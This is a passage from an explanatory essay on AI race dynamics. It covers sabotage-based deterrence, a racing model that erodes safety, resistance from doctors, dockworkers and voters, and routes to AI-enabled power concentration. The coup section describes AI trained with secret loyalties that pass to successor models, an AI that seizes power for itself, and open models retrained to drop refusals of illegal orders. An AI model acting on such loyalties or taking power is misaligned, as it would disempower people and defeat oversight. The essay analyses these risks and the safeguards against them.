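Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that its rivals would disrupt any project close to superintelligence, so none would try to build it alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists steps a saboteur could take, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

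Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that is difficult to miss, whereas sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so it depends on spotting the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate, to watch and verify one another's projects, to prepare methods of sabotage and to build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill few civilians.

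AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't watch one another well enough for deterrence to work. Outsiders can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than American ones. By the article's count, at least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, and China would have to watch them all.

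Poor information could cause an unnecessary attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would notice 90 per cent of the time if it were, and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. About two alarms in three would then be false. Waiting for confirmation would make a mistake less likely, but in the accelerating example a three-month wait in the ninth month would let the leader complete ten more doublings. A government that expected its rival to reason this way might strike first.

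Spying to check on a rival's progress can also reveal how to copy it. Copying might stabilise the situation by shrinking the leader's advantage, but it would also help the spying country compete. Governments would have trouble telling whether a rival was spying to monitor or to copy, and each might treat any intrusion as theft.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a software explosion. In the growth equation, destroying half of a company's chips slows its progress by only about a third, and destroying nine-tenths still leaves it with a quarter of its old speed. Better algorithms would survive in backups. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, enforcement by force has to assume that states can recognise some level of AI progress and that intervening at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI. An accelerating software loop makes the second assumption doubtful unless the saboteur can destroy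 nearly all the chips or strike repeatedly.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the concern that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable. This creates a trade-off, because the security measures that protect a company's model weights from theft also protect its project from sabotage.

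In reply to such criticisms, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the tension comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. It argues that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so governments can only try to make the threat of sabotage less dangerous. It is plausible that governments would be tempted to interfere, but a government that wants to stop a project may not know where it is or how to stop it.

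An agreement could reduce the guesswork. Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. The remote kill switches in the AI Futures Project's Plan A serve a similar purpose, with much less risk of hitting the wrong target.

### How a race erodes caution

Even a mistaken belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous, because it gives every competitor a reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would go in cutting them.

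In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

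Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the chance that the AI works multiplied by how much the team minds a rival succeeding. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when safety is

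s = µ / (e × n)

or 1 if that is larger. More rivals and more enmity both mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because skill matters more and cutting corners gains less.

Similar calculations cover teams that know their own capability, or everybody's. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
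|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking big risks. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4 per cent.

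More information increases the danger in every row of the table, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the best team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes the greatest risks when the second team is close behind. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close and has less reason to take risks. The same result implies that a large lead lets the leader be careful, although it also frightens everyone else.

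The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model allows only one winner, treats safety purely as a handicap, and leaves out sabotage and agreements to stop. In practice, safety work can also make a product more useful, and companies selling similar models can all profit. The model applies best if the first powerful AI brings a decisive advantage, and enmity would be high among governments that believed this.

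Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to watch one another closely, but if governments learn that the race is close and have no agreement to slow down, each has more reason to cut corners. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Monitoring is therefore more likely to reduce the danger if governments have already agreed how to respond when it shows that somebody is pulling ahead.

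## Interest groups, workers and voters

The governments and companies in an AI race need other people's cooperation. Doctors have to let AI treat patients, dockworkers have to work beside new machines, and towns have to accept data centres. Many of these people would prefer AI to move more slowly, and some can slow it down. Their success often depends more on how much each of them has at stake than on their numbers.

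The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group whose members each have little at stake, nearly everyone does so. In a small group with a lot at stake, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, and members can see who isn't contributing. A large group can still organise if it can compel its members to contribute, as a union does with compulsory dues.

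Suppose, using made-up numbers, that automating American ports would save shoppers $2 billion a year and cost 25,000 dockworkers $40,000 a year each, or $1 billion in all. The country would gain overall, but the saving comes to only about $6 a year for each American. Few people would write to a senator over that, while every dockworker would have a good reason to strike.

### Who gains from speed and who from delay

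Frontier companies, their investors and their suppliers gain most from faster AI development, and they are few enough to organise. Delay mainly helps people whose income or surroundings AI threatens, such as doctors, dockworkers and the neighbours of a planned data centre. These groups are also small enough to organise.

Two much larger groups are harder to organise: customers who would pay less for medicine or shipping if machines did more of the work, and everyone who would suffer if an intelligence explosion went badly. Their stake could be enormous, but one person's effort would barely change the outcome, so most people would leave it to others.

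Olson's reasoning suggests that AI companies will usually win disputes over building AI, where their opponents are scattered, but will often fail to get it into workplaces protected by a profession or union. Recent cases only partly fit this pattern.

### Doctors and dockworkers

American states normally let only doctors and a few other clinicians prescribe drugs. Utah has waived that rule for a handful of companies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a state rule for one product for up to a year, and extend the relief twice, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

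The first pilot began in January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, and at first a doctor reviews every renewal. Once doctors have reviewed 250 renewals within a group of medicines and the office approves, the AI can send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacist.

In April Utah's medical licensing board, which nobody had consulted, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still checking every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months the AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations and wanted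 more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the others.

The board did gain some influence. Utah dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and when Nolla Health's AI began writing new acne prescriptions on 5 October, a doctor chosen by the board oversaw the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Human oversight of Nolla's AI loosens in stages:

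| Patients | Who checks the prescriptions |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Doctors approve each one before it goes out |
| Next 400 | The AI sends them, and a doctor reviews them weekly |
| After that | A doctor checks at least 10% each month |

The AI has to agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time to reach the second stage. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short, although renewing a heart drug and choosing an acne cream are different tasks.

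Doctors are the kind of small, organised group that Olson expected to win, but they lost the main argument in Utah because the state's commerce department made the decision and the board could only advise. Even a group with a lot at stake needs some way to block decisions it opposes.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts had bargaining power because they could close the ports. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024, and automation was the most contentious issue. The settlement raises top pay by 62 per cent over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour (Wiseman, 2025, *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*). Ports gained more freedom to introduce new technology, but they have to hire workers when they do.

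The contract, which the employers' alliance USMX has published, bans fully automated terminals until the end of September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may run cranes in the storage yard remotely, with at least one operator per machine when the yard is serving ships and trucks at once. Before introducing most other new technology, an employer has to negotiate staffing. If local talks fail after 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, and the dispute then goes to an arbitrator within another 30. The union can therefore delay a new machine for six months or more, but it can't block one permanently unless the contract bans it.

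The union's previous contract already banned full automation, as S&P Global (2023) noted, so the union did not win that ban in this dispute. The west coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, accepted automation from 2008 in return for better benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025), which gives the employers' side. CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike* says the country's only three fully automated terminals are in California. It also cites a Spanish research centre that in 2023 found no clear evidence that automated terminals perform better, so the east coast may not have lost much by waiting.

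A small number of workers can stop a port. In November 2026, 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach nearly went on strike over a new contract, in a dispute that did not concern automation. They make up about 2 per cent of their union's workforce there, but thousands of others were ready to honour their picket line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026).

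### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other counts differ slightly, depending on what they include.

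An opposition group estimated that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Even if the true ratio was much lower, money did not decide these votes. Olson's theory explains why people fail to organise, but a ballot measure removes most of that difficulty. A few committed residents can collect the signatures, and everyone else only has to mark a ballot they were already filling in. The drawbacks of a data centre, such as noise, water use and possibly higher electricity bills, also fall heavily on its neighbours, while better AI benefits people everywhere.

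Local politicians have noticed the opposition to data centres. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030.

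The measures are narrower than the results suggest. Many apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects approved projects, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The article adds that existing data centres may charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. Some of the industry could therefore profit from the restrictions, especially companies that secured their sites early.

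A limit of 25 megawatts is still far too low for frontier AI. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes* reports that OpenAI has secured eight gigawatts of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio. That is 320 times the limit. Local opponents would probably find the campus harder to stop because it is a partnership with the US Department of Energy.

Nobody knows how much computing power local opposition has prevented so far. According to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, found that it blocked eight projects and delayed nine, together worth $98 billion, between March and June 2025. The $98 billion figure overstates the loss, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move elsewhere. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to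 oppose.

### Staff and donors

People inside frontier companies could slow research more directly than any town. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, only the option of one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

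Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a tally in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. An unusual number of senior people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Yet almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, by the count in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. Some employees may have doubted that their managers would welcome the letter as warmly as the companies did in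 public.

A dispute over election money is better evidence of staff influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal rules for AI. He planned to give another $25 million but dropped the idea after an outcry from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The employees were angry about the network's campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

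Anthropic backed a rival group, Public First Action. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety |
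| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

The first group's success rate looks better, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In the contest both sides cared about most, Bores lost the Democratic primary by 39 per cent to 35, although his supporters spent $15 million and his opponents about $8 million. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed the state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

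Olson would have expected a small, rich industry to lobby together. AI companies instead spent against each other, partly because they disagree about the danger. The group that wants fewer rules still has the easier task, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined minority can block it. Voters lean towards more rules. In a CNBC poll summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52 per cent wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32 per cent did not.

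### When ability and use drift apart

Licensing boards and dock unions can directly slow only the use of AI, not its development. Utah's doctors could have ended the pilot without delaying any company's next model. If this kind of resistance spread to most of the economy, it could deprive the software loop of funding, but it is far from that widespread. Anthropic took in $17 billion in one quarter while AI prescribing in Utah amounted to a few small pilots.

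AI's abilities could therefore get far ahead of its adoption. The AI Futures Project thinks AI as good as top experts at virtually all office work could well arrive before 2028, and the dockworkers' ban on full automation lasts until almost three years after that. Politicians have reasons to widen this gap, since they can support AI companies and protect existing jobs at the same time. President Trump has vowed to make America the "AI capital of the world", and he also backed the dockworkers against automation, which the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) called a major boost to its negotiations.

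A wide gap between what AI can do and how it is used would make an intelligence explosion harder to notice and the eventual change more abrupt. If a state's doctors kept AI from prescribing until after several years of rapid progress, they would then face a far more capable system than the one they had first kept out.

Resistance to data centres affects the supply of compute, which the software loop needs, but only after a delay. The first part of OpenAI's Ohio campus is due to start operating in 2028, so a ban passed in 2026 would mostly remove chips that companies would have used from about 2028 onwards. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If it is right, the November votes will have little effect on the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

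The growth equation for the software loop implies that even a real shortage of chips would slow research less than proportionally. A company could also protect its research by giving customers less computing power. Local opposition might then slow the use of AI more than its development, which is probably not what voters worried about superintelligence want.

The votes matter much more if takeoff is slow and depends on new buildings, because each one needs a site.

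### Does competition override resistance?

Many people doubt that such groups can hold AI back for long, because they expect companies and investment to go wherever the rules are loosest. The staff letter supports part of this argument, saying that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Utah gives the argument some support. Its AI office, which has a mandate to foster innovation, overrode the doctors' objections. But a waiver in Utah does not let a company prescribe in other states, so competition can open one market without opening the rest.

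The docks are a clear counterexample. Employers warned that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, but still accepted a ban on full automation until 2030. A shipping company can't unload goods for Boston in Rotterdam, so the union had little to fear from foreign ports. Resistance is likelier to end as it did on the west coast, where employers paid for it. In the hypothetical port example, automation saved $2 billion and cost dockworkers $1 billion, so the savings could fully compensate the workers with $1 billion left over. If AI makes large gains possible, buying out small groups could become cheap, provided that those who gain are willing to pay.

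Companies can move data centres much more easily than ports. In WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), an industry lobbyist said he hoped Ohio would not "send us to other states". Moving works only while enough other places want data centres, and the next town may object too, since 63 per cent of registered voters in the CNBC poll said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of home. Developers could also build abroad, or the federal government could override local bans, citing the race with China.

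Competition for researchers strengthens employees' resistance inside companies, but resigning is a weak way to slow the whole industry, because a researcher who leaves one frontier company in protest may then speed up another.

Ohio may offer a better test in 2027. Campaigners there want a vote on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. If it passed and the planned projects moved to neighbouring states, that would support the competition argument. If those states copied the ban, companies would have much more trouble finding sites.

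## Who would gain power

Dockworkers can strike effectively because ports can't unload ships without them. If machines did the work, a strike would cost employers very little. Most arguments that AI will concentrate power apply this reasoning to the other people rulers and owners depend on, including soldiers, officials, taxpayers and customers.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It calls concentration extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, and nobody can later contest or reverse this. Great wealth alone doesn't meet this test, because a very rich company may still have to obey courts and keep its customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has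 to explain why the available ways to correct it would fail.

Power today is unequal but far from this extreme. No country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's output and no company for as much as 1 per cent, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

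Writers on the subject describe three main routes to extreme concentration of power. In a seizure, a small group uses AI to take control. In erosion, people hand more and more decisions to AI until they have little influence left. In neglect, those already in charge keep their power but stop investing in everyone else. Unlike the other two, erosion might leave nobody in control, because even company directors and presidents could end up approving decisions they don't understand.

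### Seizure

The main account of this route is *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who seizes a state today needs many people to help or stand aside, and some of them may refuse.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work, from planning and hacking to fighting.
3. A small group could control enough of that AI.
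4. Nobody else would notice in time, or have AI good enough to stop the group.

A state is safer when plotters need many people to seize power. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. A plot that needs 500 people has less than one chance in 20,000 of staying secret. With 50 people the chance is 36 per cent, and with five it is 90 per cent. But real plotters choose their allies carefully, and soldiers often follow whichever side they expect to win. A few battalions have sometimes taken a country because other forces chose not to intervene.

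The paper names three risk factors that each make it easier for a few people to control the AI. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly answer to one leader instead of to the law. The second is secret loyalty, where AI seems to work normally while serving whoever arranged its training. If such a system helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far better than anyone else's.

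Heads of state, military officers and company leaders would exploit these in different ways:

| Who | What they already control | How AI could help them seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Armed forces, police and legal authority | Orders military AI that obeys the president instead of the constitution |
| Military officers | Weapons and the units that use them | Direct autonomous weapons without needing soldiers who might refuse |
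| Company leaders | Training and the newest models | Plant secret loyalties, or keep the best model for themselves |

A head of state usually needs a company to build the AI, and a company leader has no army. An alliance between the two would be especially dangerous because it would combine the state's authority and military with the company leader's ability to shape the AI. Hackers with a large enough lead could also disable other people's military systems or take them over.

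A takeoff of months would make it easier for a group to gain power this way, because a short head start could grow into exclusive access to the most capable models. Auditors with older models might be unable to find a secret loyalty in the newest one, and the group might act before a legislature understood what had happened.

Armies can't buy and install autonomous weapons in a few months, so a very fast takeoff would mainly help company leaders and hackers, whose advantage lies in software. Heads of state and military officers could get their chance to gain power over many years, as armies automated, even if AI improved slowly.

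Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would be relying on it to seize power without enough people to keep it in check. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself, which might deter sensible plotters.

That is a weak safeguard, because people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death. The deterrent would also disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that such AI would still give immense power to whoever controlled it.

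Mature democracies almost never have coups, which is better evidence against this route. But those democracies have needed human soldiers and officials, so their record doesn't show how safe a state would be without them. A group that took over one government would still have to deal with the others, including any with nuclear weapons.

### Erosion

People could lose power without any plot, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

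1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
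5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can spread.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP as income. If AI did the work, much less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A belief that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. AI could also replace the police officers who question orders and the officials who use their judgement when a rule would have a cruel result.

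Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. The relative kind could develop unnoticed. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of spending and automated firms direct 5 per cent. If the spending people direct grows by 3 per cent a year and the firms' spending grows by 20 per cent, people will be more than twice as rich after 30 years but will direct only about 16 per cent of spending.

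Neither growth rate changes in that example, so erosion can happen without an intelligence explosion. It requires AI that becomes better than people at most kinds of work, and competition that puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. A company that waits for a human manager to approve each decision would lose to one that doesn't. An explosion would shorten the process, while a slow takeoff would give people more time to respond but make each step easier to overlook.

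Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct drift in another moves the problem instead of solving it. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Owning shares might not protect people either, since England's landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer.

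This reply shows that a correction can create new risks, but not that every correction must fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another gap in gradual scenarios, which assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. Unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could cut off the money and electricity that AI development needs. Automated firms might eventually replace consumers by trading with one another, but during the transition AI companies would still depend on people who were losing their incomes.

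*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on institutions still being aligned enough with people's interests to correct themselves. Where governments already ignore their people, AI would have less of this alignment to erode, but people would also have fewer ways to respond.

### Neglect

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future government with one that lives on oil. Their argument runs as follows:

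1. States and companies invest in people because people bring them taxes or profits, or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI that replaces workers would bring in revenue without them.
3. Like oil, this AI would need a lot of capital, so a few companies and states would control it.
4. Leaders would then have little reason to pay for schools, hospitals or welfare, and most would follow their incentives.

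Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. It would be a warning sign if a rich democracy came to depend that heavily on AI companies for revenue.

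Governments would stop needing most citizens, and so be free to neglect them, only if AI replaced most workers. That requires capable robots as well as software, but not an intelligence explosion. Drago and Laine expect a fairly slow takeoff with several powerful competitors. They still think speed matters, since losing most jobs within one election cycle would leave voters little time to organise while governments still needed them.

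Voters could choose to share the wealth. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that cultures and institutions can resist material incentives for a long time, but argues that these incentives shape societies in the long run. On this view, voting rights might not last once governments stopped needing voters.

Power could also become concentrated while voting continued. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which candidates compete by offering people money, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

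### Do rulers share power because they need people?

All three routes depend on the assumption that ordinary people have power partly because rulers need their labour, taxes or military service. If so, AI that supplied these instead would remove much of the protection people have now.

Historical evidence supports the idea that people have more power when their rulers depend on them. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and soldiers for war had to bargain with the people who supplied them, and Kulveit and colleagues cite his work for the claim that this made states more responsive. The political scientist Margaret Levi showed how much governments rely on people to pay taxes without being constantly forced to. Weapons may matter too. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and power became centralised. Iron was common enough to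 arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and economic inequality then fell, according to research cited in *The Intelligence Curse*.

However, rulers have often taken what they needed without sharing power. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work or fight. After the Black Death made workers scarce, English peasants gradually escaped serfdom, while landowners in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Prussia had compulsory military service from 1814 but did not become a democracy. The Soviet Union depended on its people's labour and military service and gave them very little say.

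Some people have power even though rulers need little from them. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but governments spend heavily on their pensions because they vote. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, decades before it introduced conscription in 1916. Pensioners show that people can keep a right after they stop providing the work or military service that may have won it. These cases don't fully refute the argument that power depends on being needed, since pensioners vote alongside workers, who expect to retire themselves.

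Evidence from resource-rich states is also mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which found that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oil money alone can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt.

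Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. The political scientist Victor Menaldo argues that bad institutions cause the failures that others blame on oil, and that oil can even help weak states develop and become more democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that any political curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource money helped them industrialise, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

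The oil evidence gives only modest support to the claim that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. It suggests that strong democracies could share the income from AI if they built the means to do so early.

But even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials, so none of these cases shows what a ruler would do without them. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolts easy to spot and defeat, which would remove the threat that may have helped Oman's people. The argument that rulers would neglect their people depends on the disputed evidence about taxes, but the argument that someone could use AI to seize power needs only the simpler premise that people can refuse orders and AI might not.

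### When power would spread

AI could also spread power more widely. Several companies sell models of similar quality, Chinese firms give away models only some months behind the best, and running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. If this continued, a newspaper, a court or an opposition party could have AI nearly as good as a government's. Personal computers similarly spread a technology that had mainly served large organisations. Most people who hold power today would lose it if one group took control, so they have a strong reason to resist.

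This outcome depends partly on the gap between the best AI and what everyone else can use staying small. But an accelerating software feedback loop would widen even a lead of a few months.

Outsiders need chips as well as free models to have influence comparable to that of AI companies, because an organisation that can run ten million copies of a model is more powerful than one that can run only ten. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Free models do help outsiders check what companies say about AI.

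Companies have to remain real rivals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 per cent of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces. Three rivals are much better than one, since customers can switch. But a government seeking to direct most business use of AI would have to win over only three companies. Competition among American and Chinese firms also does little for countries without AI companies of their own. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, called poorer countries "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer ones.

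Governments also have to be able to tolerate widely available AI. If anybody could use it to make a biological weapon, governments would have a strong reason to tightly restrict it. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes such dangers seriously, but in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) warns that a few companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced AI. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough money to compete with those companies, but not openness regardless of the danger.

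Access to AI wouldn't guarantee anyone an income. If everybody had the same excellent AI lawyer, people couldn't earn much by selling its advice. The money would go to the owners of things that remained scarce, such as land, energy and chips. Wide access might prevent a coup but still leave most people economically dependent on a small group of owners.

A slow takeoff is much more likely than a fast one to satisfy these conditions. The present market is somewhat reassuring, but a company that stopped selling its best model would violate the first condition, and the frontier companies already hold some models back.

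### Safeguards

Most proposed safeguards address one route and do little about the others:

| Safeguard | Seizure | Erosion | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties, and better security inside AI companies | Helps a lot | Little effect | Little effect |
| Military AI that obeys the law and answers to several people | Helps a lot | Little effect | Little effect |
| Access to the best models for legislatures and auditors | Helps | Helps officials keep up | Little effect |
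| Cheap AI and open models | Help if the leader isn't far ahead | May speed it up | Delay it by helping people earn |
| Public stakes in AI companies that pay citizens an income | Little effect | Protect incomes but increase dependence on the state | Help as long as voters can defend them |
| Human approval of important decisions, and a ban on AI owning assets | Little effect | Slow it if most countries take part | Little effect |

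Open models may speed up the erosion of human control because more competitors mean more pressure to let AI make decisions. They can also weaken the safeguards against a seizure of power. A company can train its AI to refuse illegal orders, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to accept them. If the company instead offers wide access through its own service, the refusals stay in place, but the company can withdraw access.

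Developers have rules against their models helping with power grabs. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models respond when users try to shift power, notes that Anthropic prohibits help with illegitimate concentration of power and OpenAI prohibits help with eroding civic participation. The test checks whether a model's answers depend on who asks, in which language and whom the request would affect. Such testing is useful against outsiders who misuse a public model, but company leaders could still train a private version without the rules, so audits have to cover internal models.

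80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Giving a legislature, courts and outside auditors access as well would reduce that risk.

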